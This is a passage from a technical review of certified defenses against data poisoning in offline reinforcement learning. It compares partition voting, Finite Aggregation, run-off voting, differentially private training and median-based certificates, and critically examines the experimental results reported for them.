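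If the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided it uses the most data-efficient learner. A developer can make each partition just large enough to learn from, which gives $N/n$ voters. If a share $p_1$ of them chooses the leading label and a share $p_2$ the runner-up, the threshold is about

$$\frac{p_1 - p_2}{2} \cdot \frac{N}{n}.$$

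For example, suppose a learner needs 2,000 examples to get 80% of the votes for the right label and 20% for the runner-up. With 100,000 examples, there are 50 voters, and the threshold is about $0.3 \times 50 = 15$. The conjectured limit is a constant times 50. The constant is unknown, so another defense could still tolerate several times as much poison as voting does. The conjecture rules out a method whose advantage keeps growing as the learning problem gets harder or the dataset gets larger.

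It also suggests a better learner may help more than a better voting rule. If a new learner needed only 1,000 examples for the same result, the developer could double the number of partitions, and the threshold would rise to 30. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on copies of the images altered in more varied ways. On CIFAR-10, the improved classifiers matched the old ones' accuracy with half the data, and the attack size the vote was certified to withstand roughly doubled. On traffic signs, they needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and the certified attack size more than tripled.

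One apparent counterexample was a defense based on nearest neighbors, which beat partition voting when the required accuracy was low. But when the voters used a learner built from the same image features, the vote certified about as much as the nearest-neighbor defense. This suggests that the advantage had come from the learner.

Wang and Feizi use the same ratio to estimate how many partitions a dataset can support. They divide the dataset's size by the number of examples one model needs to approach the target accuracy. A developer can find that number by training a few models on small fractions of the data. Wang and Feizi found that accurate votes generally required fairly accurate models, although many weak models could in principle combine into an accurate vote.

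The conjecture concerns classification from independent examples, so it doesn't directly cover policies, but a similar limit applies to a log of trajectories. Suppose only 20 trajectories pass a certain set of roadworks, and they are the only evidence of which of two lanes is open. In one possible log, all 20 show that the left lane is open, and in another, all 20 show the right lane open. An attacker could turn either log into the same mixed log, with ten trajectories supporting each lane, by replacing ten trajectories, which is an attack of size 20. A policy trained on the mixed log will choose the wrong lane in one of the two cases, so no training method can guarantee the correct lane in both against attacks of this size. Adding partitions or changing the voting rule can't remove this limit, but more trajectories past the roadworks would raise it.

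### Finite Aggregation

Improvements in the constant factor can still be useful. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, get higher certificates by letting the voters' training sets overlap in a controlled way. Where plain voting would use $u$ partitions, Finite Aggregation does the following:

1. Hash the examples into $ud$ smaller partitions, where $d$ is a whole number chosen in advance.
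2. Copy each small partition into $d$ of the $ud$ training sets, following a fixed rule that gives every training set $d$ small partitions.
3. Train one classifier on each training set and take a vote.

In Finite Aggregation, each classifier still learns from about $1/u$ of the data, and an inserted example reaches $d$ of the $ud$ classifiers, the same share as in plain voting. The certificate can improve because it accounts for how those $d$ classifiers vote. Unless all of them support the leading label, corrupting them can't shrink the margin by the full amount. TPARL's threshold is based on the same idea, but it adds up one subpolicy's votes over several states instead of several classifiers' votes on one input.

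Suppose 12 subpolicies cast six votes to brake, three to hold speed and three to accelerate, and braking wins ties. Two corrupted subpolicies could leave braking with 4 votes and holding speed with 5, so the threshold is 1. With $d = 2$, there are 24 subpolicies, and the same proportions would give 12, 6 and 6 votes. If each small partition reaches one subpolicy that votes to brake and one that doesn't, an inserted trajectory can at most turn one vote to brake and one vote to accelerate into votes to hold speed. This cuts braking's lead over holding speed from 6 to 3. A second such trajectory produces a tie at 10, which braking wins, so the threshold is 2.

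This arrangement is favorable. If two small partitions each reached a separate pair of braking voters, poisoning both would change the vote to 8 to 10, and the threshold would be 1 again. But for the same shares of votes, the Finite Aggregation threshold is never lower than the plain voting threshold.

Wang and colleagues report that the share of test images with a certified label rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs, with the same accuracy on clean data. This requires training $d$ times as many models. With $d = 4$, for example, a developer would have to train 200 models instead of 50.

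These experiments used image classifiers, but the theorem depends only on the votes and on which voters train on each partition. It would therefore also certify the action at a state, if the hash kept each trajectory in a single partition. A return bound would be harder to adapt because one poisoned trajectory would reach several subpolicies, which might vote for different actions. Finding the smallest possible action set would then involve a covering problem like TPARL's.

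### Run-Off Election

Wang and Feizi also describe Run-Off Election, a two-stage vote that raises the certified thresholds of both plain partition voting and Finite Aggregation. The first stage selects the two labels with the most votes, and in the second stage every model votes for one of those two. The models' training sets don't change, so the method needs no extra training.

The second stage helps when the margin is small because subpolicies that prefer the winner to the runner-up voted for a third option. Suppose 20 of 50 subpolicies vote to brake, 18 to hold speed and 12 to accelerate, and braking wins ties. PARL's threshold is then 1. If the 12 that voted to accelerate all prefer braking to holding speed, braking wins a run-off between the two by 32 to 18, and an attacker would have to corrupt eight subpolicies to reverse that result.

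The first stage is easier to attack. Five corrupted subpolicies could change the vote to 15 for braking, 19 for holding speed and 16 for accelerating, which would keep braking out of the run-off. Four aren't enough, because braking and accelerating would tie at 16 and braking would go through. If the 18 subpolicies that voted to hold speed also prefer braking to accelerating, the threshold is 4.

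A policy can use this rule if its subpolicies rank the actions instead of outputting only the top one. DQN subpolicies can rank them by estimated return. The rule can help only when there are at least three actions, because with two the second stage repeats the first.

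## What was certified in experiments, and what it cost

In 2022, Wu and colleagues tested the three voting rules in the Atari games Freeway and Breakout and in the driving simulator Highway. They split each log into 30 or 50 partitions, and also tried 100 in Highway. They trained the subpolicies with DQN, QR-DQN or C51. QR-DQN and C51 estimate a probability distribution over each action's future return, while DQN estimates only the average.

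The experiments measured action stability by computing the threshold at every step of episodes lasting up to 1,000 steps in the Atari games and 30 steps in Highway. The results are averages over 20 runs with different randomness in the environment, so the spread between runs doesn't show how much retraining the subpolicies would change the results.

### Average thresholds

The table gives the average threshold per step for DQN subpolicies. TPARL used a window of four states, and DPARL could choose windows of up to five.

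| Environment | PARL, 30 partitions | PARL, 50 partitions | TPARL, 50 partitions | DPARL, 50 partitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 9.90 | 16.78 | 17.16 | 16.88 |
| Breakout | 1.08 | 2.07 | 1.92 | 1.55 |
| Highway | 4.38 | 7.16 | 6.27 | 6.32 |

Under PARL, an average of 16.78 corresponds to a vote of roughly 42 to 8. In Breakout, the average margin was only about five votes out of 50. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, so an average step could withstand eight replacements in Freeway, three in Highway and one in Breakout.

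Adding partitions raised the thresholds almost in proportion. The highest possible threshold is 15 with 30 partitions and 25 with 50. The average threshold in Freeway was 66% of the maximum with 30 partitions and 67% with 50. It was 29% both times in Highway, and rose from 7% to 8% in Breakout. With 50 partitions, each subpolicy had 60% as much data as with 30, but the subpolicies agreed about as strongly. These logs could probably have supported more than 50 partitions.

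The training algorithm mattered less. Wu and colleagues concluded from the share of steps that reach each threshold that QR-DQN and C51 consistently did better than DQN. The averages support this less clearly. Under PARL with 50 partitions, the three algorithms' averages were within 0.04 of one another in Freeway. In Highway, C51 averaged 7.95, DQN 7.16 and QR-DQN 6.52.

Pooling votes over time also changed the averages very little. With 50 partitions, it raised the Freeway averages for every algorithm, but by less than one trajectory; the largest gain was from 16.82 to 17.61. In Breakout and Highway, both pooled rules averaged below PARL for every algorithm. *COPA*'s abstract says temporal aggregation can significantly improve the certificates, but these averages give that claim little support. Liu and colleagues later treated the three rules as effectively interchangeable in action stability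 and used only PARL in their comparison.

### The ceiling and the size of the log

A threshold of 25 is very small compared with these logs, which contain 121,892 trajectories for Freeway and 209,049 for Breakout. Wu and colleagues report that the highest threshold at any step was about 0.02% of the log in Freeway and 0.01% in Breakout. For replaced trajectories, the percentages are half as large.

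They argue that certifying against poisoning may be inherently hard, and point out that Levine and Feizi's certificate for traffic signs covered only 20 images, or about 0.05% of the training set. This comparison favors the policies, because the 20 images are a median, whereas the percentages for the two games come from the most stable step.

The low percentages follow largely from the number of partitions. Let $N$ be the number of trajectories in the log and $m = N/u$ the average number per partition. Since no threshold can exceed $u/2$, the largest fraction of the log that a certificate can cover is

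$$\frac{\overline{K}}{N} \le \frac{u/2}{N} = \frac{1}{2m}.$$

The fraction depends only on partition size. If the log grows but the number of partitions stays the same, the partitions get bigger and the fraction shrinks. To certify up to 1% of a log, a developer needs partitions of 50 trajectories or fewer, even if every vote is unanimous.

| Trajectories in the log | Highest threshold with 50 partitions, as a share of the log | Partitions needed to raise that share to 1% |
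|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.25% | 200 |
| 121,892 (Freeway) | 0.02% | 2,438 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0025% | 20,000 |

The shrinking share matters if the number of forged episodes grows with the log. An attacker who can upload at most ten forged episodes is no stronger against a larger log, and the extra honest data may help the subpolicies agree. But if one contributor in a thousand is hostile, a log ten times as large will contain about ten times as many forgeries, and 50 partitions will soon be too few.

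### Return bounds for short episodes

Wu and colleagues computed the return bound on shortened Atari episodes of 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. Liu and colleagues give the default lengths as 2,000 and 600 steps, so the bounds cover only the first fifth of a Freeway game and the first eighth of a Breakout game. A Highway episode has 30 steps, and the search covered all of them.

With 50 DQN subpolicies under PARL, the returns without poisoning were 4 in Freeway, 2 in Breakout and 28.31 in Highway. The bounds start from these values and can only go down as the poisoning size grows. Atari scores are whole numbers, so the Breakout bound can only be 2, 1 or 0. It can show whether an attack might keep the policy from scoring its first two points, but not how the policy would do in a whole game.

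Wu and colleagues present the bounds for larger poisoning sizes as curves. The methods rank in much the same order as they did for action stability. QR-DQN and C51 almost always had higher bounds than DQN, 50 partitions did better than 30, and pooling helped only in Freeway. Freeway could also tolerate larger attacks than the other two environments. In Highway, C51 had the highest bounds at large poisoning sizes, probably because more of its steps had high thresholds.

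Liu and colleagues summarize the Atari results for each game as the share of the log that an attacker could poison while the bound still guaranteed at least half of the return. They put this share at 0.008% for Freeway and 0.0075% for Breakout, which is about 10 and 16 trajectories, respectively, in the logs from the 2022 experiments. The Breakout figure needs some caution because it is hard to reconcile with the finding that Freeway tolerates larger attacks.

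### The cost in return

Wu and colleagues compared 50 DQN subpolicies with a single DQN policy trained on the whole log to measure how much splitting the log reduces performance when nobody tampers with it. They used the same episode lengths as for action stability.

| Environment | One policy, whole log | PARL | TPARL, 2 states | TPARL, 3 states | TPARL, 4 states | DPARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
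| Freeway | 12.00 | 10.95 | 11.60 | 12.40 | 11.65 | 11.90 |
| Breakout | 97.60 | 60.25 | 37.90 | 25.90 | 14.95 | 45.00 |
| Highway | 28.90 | 29.05 | 16.63 | 15.85 | 13.43 | 22.51 |

PARL did not reduce the return in Highway. In Freeway it reduced the return by about 9%, and pooling recovered most or all of that loss. Adding earlier votes probably cancels out some of the subpolicies' individual mistakes in Freeway because the right move there seldom changes.

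Breakout and Highway show the opposite pattern, with each extra state in TPARL's window lowering the return. This fits the idea that old votes delay the policy's response. DPARL, which can shorten its window when the current vote is clear, lost less. In Highway, DPARL changed its action at about 40% of steps, less often than PARL but more often than TPARL, and its return was also between theirs.

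The loss from splitting the log is uncertain in Breakout. The single policy's average of 97.60 has a spread of 117.28, so a few runs scored far above the rest. If the spreads are standard deviations, as in the paper's charts, the standard error of that average over 20 runs is about 26 points, compared with about 7 for PARL's average. The 37-point gap between the averages is about 1.4 times their combined standard error, so it could easily be chance.

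All the policies plotted for Breakout were still fluctuating heavily at the end of training, so a policy's score also depends partly on when training stopped. Wu and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about convergence in the Atari games without longer runs.

In Breakout, the return clearly fell, from 60.25 under PARL to 14.95 under TPARL with a window of four. The drop is about six times its standard error, and both rules use the same subpolicies. Pooling cut the return by three-quarters without improving action stability, since the average threshold didn't rise.

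Wu and colleagues see one benefit of pooling in Breakout, where scores vary less from run to run. For TPARL this is mostly because the scores are lower, since its spread is still 48% of its average, compared with 53% for PARL. DPARL's improvement is more convincing, with a spread of 30% of its average. In Highway, pooling made returns far less consistent, raising the spread from 0.62 under PARL to about 8 under both pooled rules.

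### Training and running 50 policies

Wu and colleagues trained each Atari subpolicy with 50 million samples, as many as they used for the single policy, so fifty subpolicies took 2.5 billion samples and about 50 times the computation. The training runs are independent, so a developer with enough machines can do them all at once, but each added partition still increases the total computation. At the same rate, the 2,438 partitions needed to certify up to 1% of the Freeway log would use about 122 billion samples.

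Acting is slower too, because every subpolicy has to vote at every step. The table gives the average time for one test episode of up to 1,000 steps.

| Game | One policy | DPARL, 30 partitions | DPARL, 50 partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2.53 seconds | 56.37 seconds | 79.05 seconds |
| Breakout | 2.00 seconds | 72.05 seconds | 108.05 seconds |

Over a full 1,000 steps, 79 seconds is 79 milliseconds per action. A controller that has to act 20 times a second has only 50 milliseconds for each. The times seem to include calculating the thresholds, since Wu and colleagues compare them with that calculation's complexity. A deployed policy could skip the thresholds and only count votes, and it could run the networks in parallel.

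Wang and Feizi show that partitioned training doesn't have to take more computation than ordinary training. In their tests on small photographs, each voter made 20 passes over its own partition, so the total number of images processed didn't depend on the number of partitions. They also argue that a model trained on less data doesn't need to be as large. The computation in most networks grows with the square of the layers' width, so they divided the width by the square root of the number of voters to keep the total roughly constant.

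Training all 16 voters took a total of 2.9 hours on one graphics card, compared with 5.3 hours for the single wide network. But the voters took longer to label 50,000 images in batches of 128 (119.4 seconds instead of 14.8), partly because some of the computation doesn't shrink with the square of the width.

It isn't clear how much of this saving would carry over to policies. In Freeway, most subpolicies already learned more slowly than the single policy and caught up only later, so giving each one a fiftieth of the training would probably hurt performance. Narrower networks look more promising because they would also speed up the vote, but the 2022 experiments didn't try them.

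### Why some tasks support more partitions

Wang and Feizi scored the same classifiers on easier and harder versions of one task to see how difficulty affects the number of partitions a task can support. The hardest version required the classifier's top prediction to be correct, while the easiest required only that the correct label be among its top 100 predictions out of 1,000 classes.

| Partitions | Images per partition | One voter, first guess | Vote, first guess | Vote, top 100 |
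|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281,167 | 52.53% | 52.53% | 97.03% |
| 3 | about 427,000 | 32.88% | 35.92% | 92.70% |
| 4 | about 320,000 | 24.02% | 32.06% | 91.95% |
| 9 | about 142,000 | 15.40% | 23.57% | 86.85% |
| 16 | about 80,000 | 10.93% | 18.29% | 83.17% |

Even with three partitions, the vote lost almost a third of its accuracy on the hard version of the task, while on the easy version it kept about 90% with nine. Both columns describe the same trained networks, so only the difficulty of the task differs.

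Narrowing the networks caused little of the loss in accuracy. With four partitions, each voter was half as wide as the single network. A network of that width trained on all the images had a top-1 accuracy of 50.72%, less than two points below the wide one. A voter trained on a quarter of the images had an accuracy of 24.02%. Most of the drop must therefore come from having less data, and voting recovered only eight points.

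These partitions also provide little robustness. Sixteen voters can certify against at most 8 changes, or 0.0006% of the images, and even that reduces first-guess accuracy here by about two-thirds.

By this standard, Freeway and Highway were easy tasks for 50 partitions. Each Freeway subpolicy learned from about 2,400 trajectories of roughly 2,000 steps, or nearly five million transitions, which helps explain why splitting the dataset reduced performance so little.

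### A second test on much smaller logs

In 2025, Liu and colleagues ran PARL as a baseline for their own method, on Atari logs of two million transitions each. They also used 50 partitions, so each subpolicy trained on about 40,000 transitions. The table compares their DQN results with those from 2022.

| | Freeway, 2022 | Freeway, 2025 | Breakout, 2022 | Breakout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories in the log | 121,892 | 976 | 209,049 | 3,648 |
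| Trajectories per partition | 2,438 | 20 | 4,181 | 73 |
| Average threshold | 16.78 | 10.1 | 2.07 | 6.6 |
| Highest threshold, share of the log | 0.02% | 1.3% | 0.01% | 0.7% |

The Freeway results fit the argument about data. With about 20 trajectories each, the subpolicies agreed less, and the average threshold fell by 40%. But as a share of the log, the highest threshold was about 65 times as large, because the log was so much smaller. A percentage from one log is therefore a poor guide to the method's robustness on another.

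In Breakout, the average threshold tripled even though the log was 57 times smaller, and the highest threshold was 25, the most that 50 partitions allow. Low thresholds therefore don't seem to be a fixed property of Breakout. Liu and colleagues don't discuss the difference. The logs may have come from players of different skill, which could matter because subpolicies that learn from one consistent player would tend to agree more. The training details may also have differed.

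The 2025 results also give a steadier estimate of how much return PARL loses. PARL scored 16.4 in Freeway and 325.7 in Breakout, which is 18% and 15% lower than the 20.1 and 385.4 scored by policies from Liu and colleagues' randomized training with its noise switched off. The scores are higher than in 2022 at least partly because the 2022 episodes stopped after 1,000 steps. With C51 instead of DQN, the losses in return were similar and the thresholds slightly lower, so C51's small advantage in the 2022 averages did not reappear.

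As of October 2026, there was no other known replication, no known larger test, and no known use of these voting rules with newer offline algorithms. The published results use DQN, QR-DQN and C51, which were introduced between 2013 and 2018 and have no special correction for learning from a fixed log. Wu and colleagues have released code for the Atari and Highway experiments. Because the certificates depend only on the subpolicies' votes, a newer algorithm with discrete actions could replace DQN without any change to the proofs.

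## Certificates for continuous actions and random environments

Voting works only when policies choose from a short list of actions, which many control tasks don't have. A steering angle is a real number, so 50 subpolicies that all steer gently left will probably output 50 different angles, such as 2.13 and 2.08 degrees. Each angle gets one vote, and the threshold is zero even though the angles are nearly equal.

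Rounding the angles to a fixed list makes voting possible again, but nearly equal angles can still round to different values. The list also grows quickly with the number of controls. A robot arm with six joints and ten settings per joint has a million combined actions, and a tree search would have to follow every action an attacker could cause.

PARL's thresholds still hold when transitions are random, but the tree search cannot be used because it needs each action to lead to exactly one next state. Liu and colleagues avoid both vote counting and tree search by adding random noise to training and limiting how much a change in the log can shift the probabilities of the resulting policies.

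### Privacy as a limit on influence

Their method uses differential privacy, which was developed for releasing statistics about sensitive data. Suppose a hospital publishes the exact number of its patients with a certain disease, once before and once after a new patient joins. Anyone who compares the two numbers can tell whether the new patient has the disease. If the hospital adds a random amount to each number, a difference of one reveals little, since the noise could easily have produced it.

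The formal definition compares two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one item. Let $P_1(S)$ and $P_2(S)$ be the probabilities that a randomized procedure's output falls in a set $S$ when the procedure runs on $D_1$ and on $D_2$. The procedure is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every $S$,

$$P_1(S) \le e^{\epsilon} P_2(S) + \delta.$$

The smaller $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the less influence one item has. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, changing one item can raise an outcome's probability to at most 1.65 times its original value, plus $\delta$.

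The limit that protects a patient in the hospital example also restricts how much a forger can affect the policy by altering the training log. Suppose that training on the clean log has a 1% chance of producing a policy that fails to brake at a certain crossing. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.001$, changing one trajectory can raise that chance to at most $1.65 \times 1\% + 0.1\%$, or about 1.75%.

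The same limit applies to anything computed from the output without using the data again. This includes a policy's return, which depends only on the policy and the environment. The argument therefore works for both continuous actions and random transitions.

### Training with noise

A neural network learns through many small corrections to its parameters, each computed from a batch of data. Private training limits how much one item can change the network and adds enough noise to hide that change. Liu and colleagues use one algorithm to protect against changed transitions and another against changed trajectories.

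The algorithm for transitions is the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism. At each training step, it does the following:

1. Put each transition in the batch with a small probability $q$.
2. Compute the correction that each transition calls for, and shrink any correction longer than a fixed length $C$.
3. Combine the corrections, add Gaussian noise in proportion to $C$ and a noise level $\sigma$, and update the network.

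(The printed pseudocode shrinks the correction for the whole batch at once. The accompanying text describes shrinking each sample's correction, which is what limits the influence of a single transition.)

A forged transition with a huge reward therefore can't push the network further than any other transition can. This isn't enough to protect against a forged trajectory, whose 2,000 transitions could all push in the same direction. For trajectories, Liu and colleagues adapt DP-FEDAVG, a federated learning algorithm that protects all of one participant's data together. It copies the current network for each sampled trajectory, trains the copy on that trajectory alone, and limits the copy's total change to length $C$. It then averages the changes and adds noise.

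Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with different random noise and treat them as samples of what the training procedure might produce. Partition voting, by contrast, requires training to be repeatable. Liu and colleagues also don't partition the log, so every policy can learn from all of it. More noise gives stronger guarantees but usually worse policies.

### From privacy to a return bound

Suppose the return of an episode is always between 0 and $b$. Let $J$ be the expected return after training on the clean log, and $\tilde{J}$ the expected return after an attack. If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ cover the whole attack, then

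$$\tilde{J} \ge e^{-\epsilon}(J - b\delta).$$

The proof writes the expected return as an integral:

$$J = \int_0^b \Pr[\text{return} > t]\, dt.$$

For every $t$, the privacy condition limits the clean probability to $e^{\epsilon}$ times the poisoned probability, plus $\delta$. Integrating over $t$ from 0 to $b$ gives $J \le e^{\epsilon}\tilde{J} + b\delta$, and rearranging gives the bound.

For example, let $J = 80$, $b = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.001$. The bound is $0.607 \times (80 - 0.1)$, or about 48.5. To guarantee half of the clean return, $\epsilon$ must be at most about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

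Negative returns weaken the guarantee, because an attack can also make bad episodes more likely. Suppose good episodes contribute 90 to the average and bad ones subtract 10, so $J$ is still 80. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, and ignoring $\delta$, the bound is $90/1.65 - 10 \times 1.65$, or about 38.

A developer also has to estimate $J$, which requires running the policies in a clean environment. Liu and colleagues play 500 episodes, ten with each of the 50 policies. For 99.9% confidence, they subtract an allowance for sampling error of up to

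$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.001)}{2 \times 500}} \approx 0.087\,b.$$

In the example, a measured average of 80 might count as only 71.3, which lowers the bound from 48.5 to about 43.2. The formula assumes 500 independent episodes, but episodes played by the same policy share the effects of randomness in that policy's training. With one episode from each policy, the allowance would be about $0.28\,b$, so the stated confidence level may be too high.

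The bound also applies only to the average over possible training runs, so a developer who trains and deploys a single noisy policy could get one that performs worse than the bound. COPA-SEARCH, where it applies, instead bounds the return of the particular policy that a given poisoned log would produce.

### The cost of each additional change

Training gives an $\epsilon$ and a $\delta$ for one changed item, and larger attacks weaken the guarantee. To see how, imagine turning the clean log into the poisoned one by changing one item at a time. Each change can multiply a probability by $e^{\epsilon}$, so after $r$ changes the factor is $e^{r\epsilon}$. The $\delta$ terms accumulate too, and later changes multiply the earlier terms:

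$$\epsilon_r = r\epsilon, \qquad \delta_r = \delta\,\frac{e^{r\epsilon} - 1}{e^{\epsilon} - 1}.$$

Liu and colleagues rely on this rule, known as group privacy, without deriving it. The table shows its effect when $J = 80$, $b = 100$, and the privacy parameters for one changed trajectory are $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.00001$.

| Changed trajectories | $\epsilon_r$ | Return bound |
|---|---|---|
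| 1 | 0.05 | 76.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 48.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 29.4 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 |

The bound drops as soon as one trajectory is changed. Partition voting can do better against small attacks, because its bound stays at the clean return until an attack is large enough to change an action.

Liu and colleagues get their best results from a variant called Rényi differential privacy. It uses a different measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which keeps a tighter account of privacy over the many noisy steps of training. This measure has an order $\alpha > 1$, and the return bound becomes

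$$\tilde{J} \ge e^{-\epsilon} J \left(\frac{J}{b}\right)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}.$$

With $J = 80$, $b = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 10$, this gives 47.3. The two versions define $\epsilon$ differently, so we can't tell which is stronger for a real policy by comparing 47.3 with 48.5. In the experiments, the Rényi version was far stronger. For DQN in Freeway at noise level 2, it certified actions against an average of 58.7 changed trajectories, compared with 0.7 for the $(\epsilon, \delta)$ version.

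### Certifying an action

For discrete actions, Liu and colleagues also certify action stability. They give each action a score, which is the probability that a policy from the noisy training procedure would choose it, and the combined policy takes the action with the highest score. Let $p_1$ be the leading action's score and $p_2$ the runner-up's. An attack covered by $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ can't change the action if

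$$e^{-\epsilon}(p_1 - \delta) > e^{\epsilon} p_2 + \delta.$$

The left side is the leader's lowest possible score after the attack, and the right side is the runner-up's highest possible score. If braking scores 90% and holding speed scores 10%, the threshold is 21 changed trajectories, using the same privacy values as in the table above.

The developer has to estimate the true scores from the votes of 50 trained policies. Even if all 50 vote to brake, another training run might produce a policy that doesn't. With three possible actions and 99.9% confidence, a unanimous vote shows only that braking has a score of at least about 85%, which makes the threshold in the example 17. Training more policies would reduce this uncertainty and could raise the threshold.

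This threshold has a small chance of being wrong, unlike one from partition voting. If the chance is 0.1% at every state, an episode of 2,000 steps could contain two wrong certificates on average.

The action certificate doesn't extend to continuous actions, so the method certifies only the return in that setting. Even with discrete actions, the two certificates apply to different ways of deploying the policies. The action certificate covers the vote of all 50 policies, whereas the return estimate comes from episodes run with a single policy.

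### Certified sizes and lost return

The table gives the DQN results for the Rényi version in the two Atari games, with 50-partition PARL for comparison. The thresholds are averages over time steps.

| Game | Training | Return without poisoning | Threshold, transitions | Threshold, trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | None | None |
| Freeway | Noise 1 | 16.9 | 128.1 | 32.6 |
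| Freeway | Noise 2 | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | PARL | 16.4 | None | 10.1 |
| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | None | None |
| Breakout | Noise 1 | 366.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | PARL | 325.7 | None | 6.6 |

At roughly the same return as PARL, noisy training had almost six times PARL's average threshold in Freeway (noise 2) but only a slightly higher one in Breakout (noise 1.5). Liu and colleagues claim in their abstract that certified sizes are five times as large, which refers to the highest threshold at any step. This was 66 for noisy training and 13 for PARL in Freeway, and 99 and 25 in Breakout.

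The highest noise level reduced DQN's return by 20% in Freeway and 30% in Breakout. C51's return in Breakout fell from 389.3 to 102.7, a loss of 74%.

The transition and trajectory thresholds protect against different attackers. In Freeway at noise 1, the average threshold was about 128 transitions or 32 trajectories, and 32 trajectories contain roughly 66,000 transitions. The trajectory certificate covers far more altered data, provided the changes are confined to a few episodes. An attacker who edits one step in each of 100 episodes exceeds the trajectory threshold but not the transition threshold. A developer must choose between the two before training. Liu and colleagues suggest a single algorithm for both as future work.

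The test of continuous actions used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and an offline algorithm called Implicit Q-Learning, with a log of 2,000 trajectories. The return was 96.5 without noise, and 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at noise levels 1, 2 and 3. Attacks on the policies trained at noise level 2 either replaced the rewards in some trajectories with random numbers or reversed their signs.

| Altered trajectories | Certified return bound | Return, random rewards | Return, reversed rewards |
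|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (10%) | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
| 400 (20%) | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

The returns stayed far above the bounds. Both attacks change only rewards and do not exploit the training procedure, so a better attack might bring the returns closer to the bounds. Still, a bound of 48.8 with a tenth of the log forged is a strong result for a task that partition voting cannot handle.

### Seven percent against 0.008%

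Liu and colleagues claim in their abstract that performance drops by at most half with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% in earlier work. Both figures are percentages of trajectories for Freeway, but they come from logs of very different sizes.

| | Freeway, COPA | Freeway, noisy training | Breakout, COPA | Breakout, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share poisoned with at least half the return guaranteed | 0.008% | 7.17% | 0.0075% | 2.05% |
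| Trajectories in the log | 121,892 | 976 | 209,049 | 3,648 |
| Trajectories poisoned | about 10 | about 70 | about 16 | about 75 |

Liu and colleagues don't say which log the 0.008% refers to. It can't be their own, because a single trajectory is 0.1% of that data, so it probably refers to the larger log from the 2022 experiments.

In Freeway, noisy training appears to tolerate about 900 times as much poisoning as a share of the log, but about seven times as much in number of trajectories. The rest of the gap is because the 2022 log is 125 times as large.

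The comparison also depends on how each method counts changes. If every change is a replacement, it becomes 70 against 5, because Wu and colleagues count each replacement as two changes and Liu and colleagues count it as one. Counting it as one may be too generous. Removing a trajectory takes away one correction of length up to $C$, while replacing it can also add another of the same length in the opposite direction. A privacy guarantee computed for insertions and removals would therefore have to count a replacement as two changes. Liu and colleagues include replacements in their definition but don't explain how their noise calculation handles them.

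The guarantees also differ. COPA's figure covers the first 400 steps of a Freeway game from a fixed start and holds with certainty. The 7.17% applies to the expected return over full games of 2,000 steps, at 99.9% confidence. Liu and colleagues don't state the noise level or training algorithm behind it. If they used DQN at noise level 3, half of the return would be 8.0, which is 40% of what the same algorithm earned without noise.

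A fairer comparison would run COPA's tree search on the log of 976 trajectories, on which Liu and colleagues used PARL only to certify actions. With 50 partitions, an attack that makes 26 changes can dictate every action, so the search could guarantee a useful return against at most 25 changes, or 2.6% of that log. Noisy training would still be ahead with 70 changes, if that figure is right, but by a factor of at least about three and far less than 900.

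### A median in place of a vote

Partitioning can also handle continuous outputs if a median replaces the vote. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) applies this idea to regression.

Suppose seven subpolicies output steering angles of −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 30 degrees. The median is 2, and replacing the 30 with a 6 would not change it. To check whether an attack could push the median above 3, we can treat each output as a vote for "at most 3" or "more than 3". The vote is 5 to 2, so an attack must corrupt two subpolicies to reverse it. Any certificate for a two-way vote therefore gives a certificate for the median.

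The result is a range that always contains the output. With an odd number of subpolicies, $K$ corrupted ones can move the median by at most $K$ places in the sorted list. In the example, the median stays between 1 and 3 degrees if one subpolicy is corrupted, and between 0 and 5 if two are. Four are a majority and can move it anywhere.

Hammoudeh and Lowd propose six certified regression methods and make no assumptions about the data's distribution or the type of model. They obtain stronger guarantees by dropping the assumption that every change to the training data is equally effective, although that analysis takes a lot of computation. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) extends the use of the median to attacks that alter a model's input features.

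Neither Wu et al. nor Liu et al. use this method for policies, but it would apply directly to a single continuous action at a given state. Whether the range is narrow enough to be useful depends on the task. For example, a car traveling at 30 meters per second and heading 2 degrees off course drifts about a meter sideways in one second.

Medians are also a poor summary when there are two good choices. If 25 subpolicies steer left around an obstacle, 25 steer right and one goes straight, the median goes straight into the obstacle. A range of possible angles at each step also doesn't bound the return, because every angle in the range may lead to a different state. Bounding the return would require a limit on how quickly small differences in action grow into large differences in reward.

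### Grouping agents instead of trajectories

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to federated training, where a hostile agent can harm the global policy through the updates it sends to the server.

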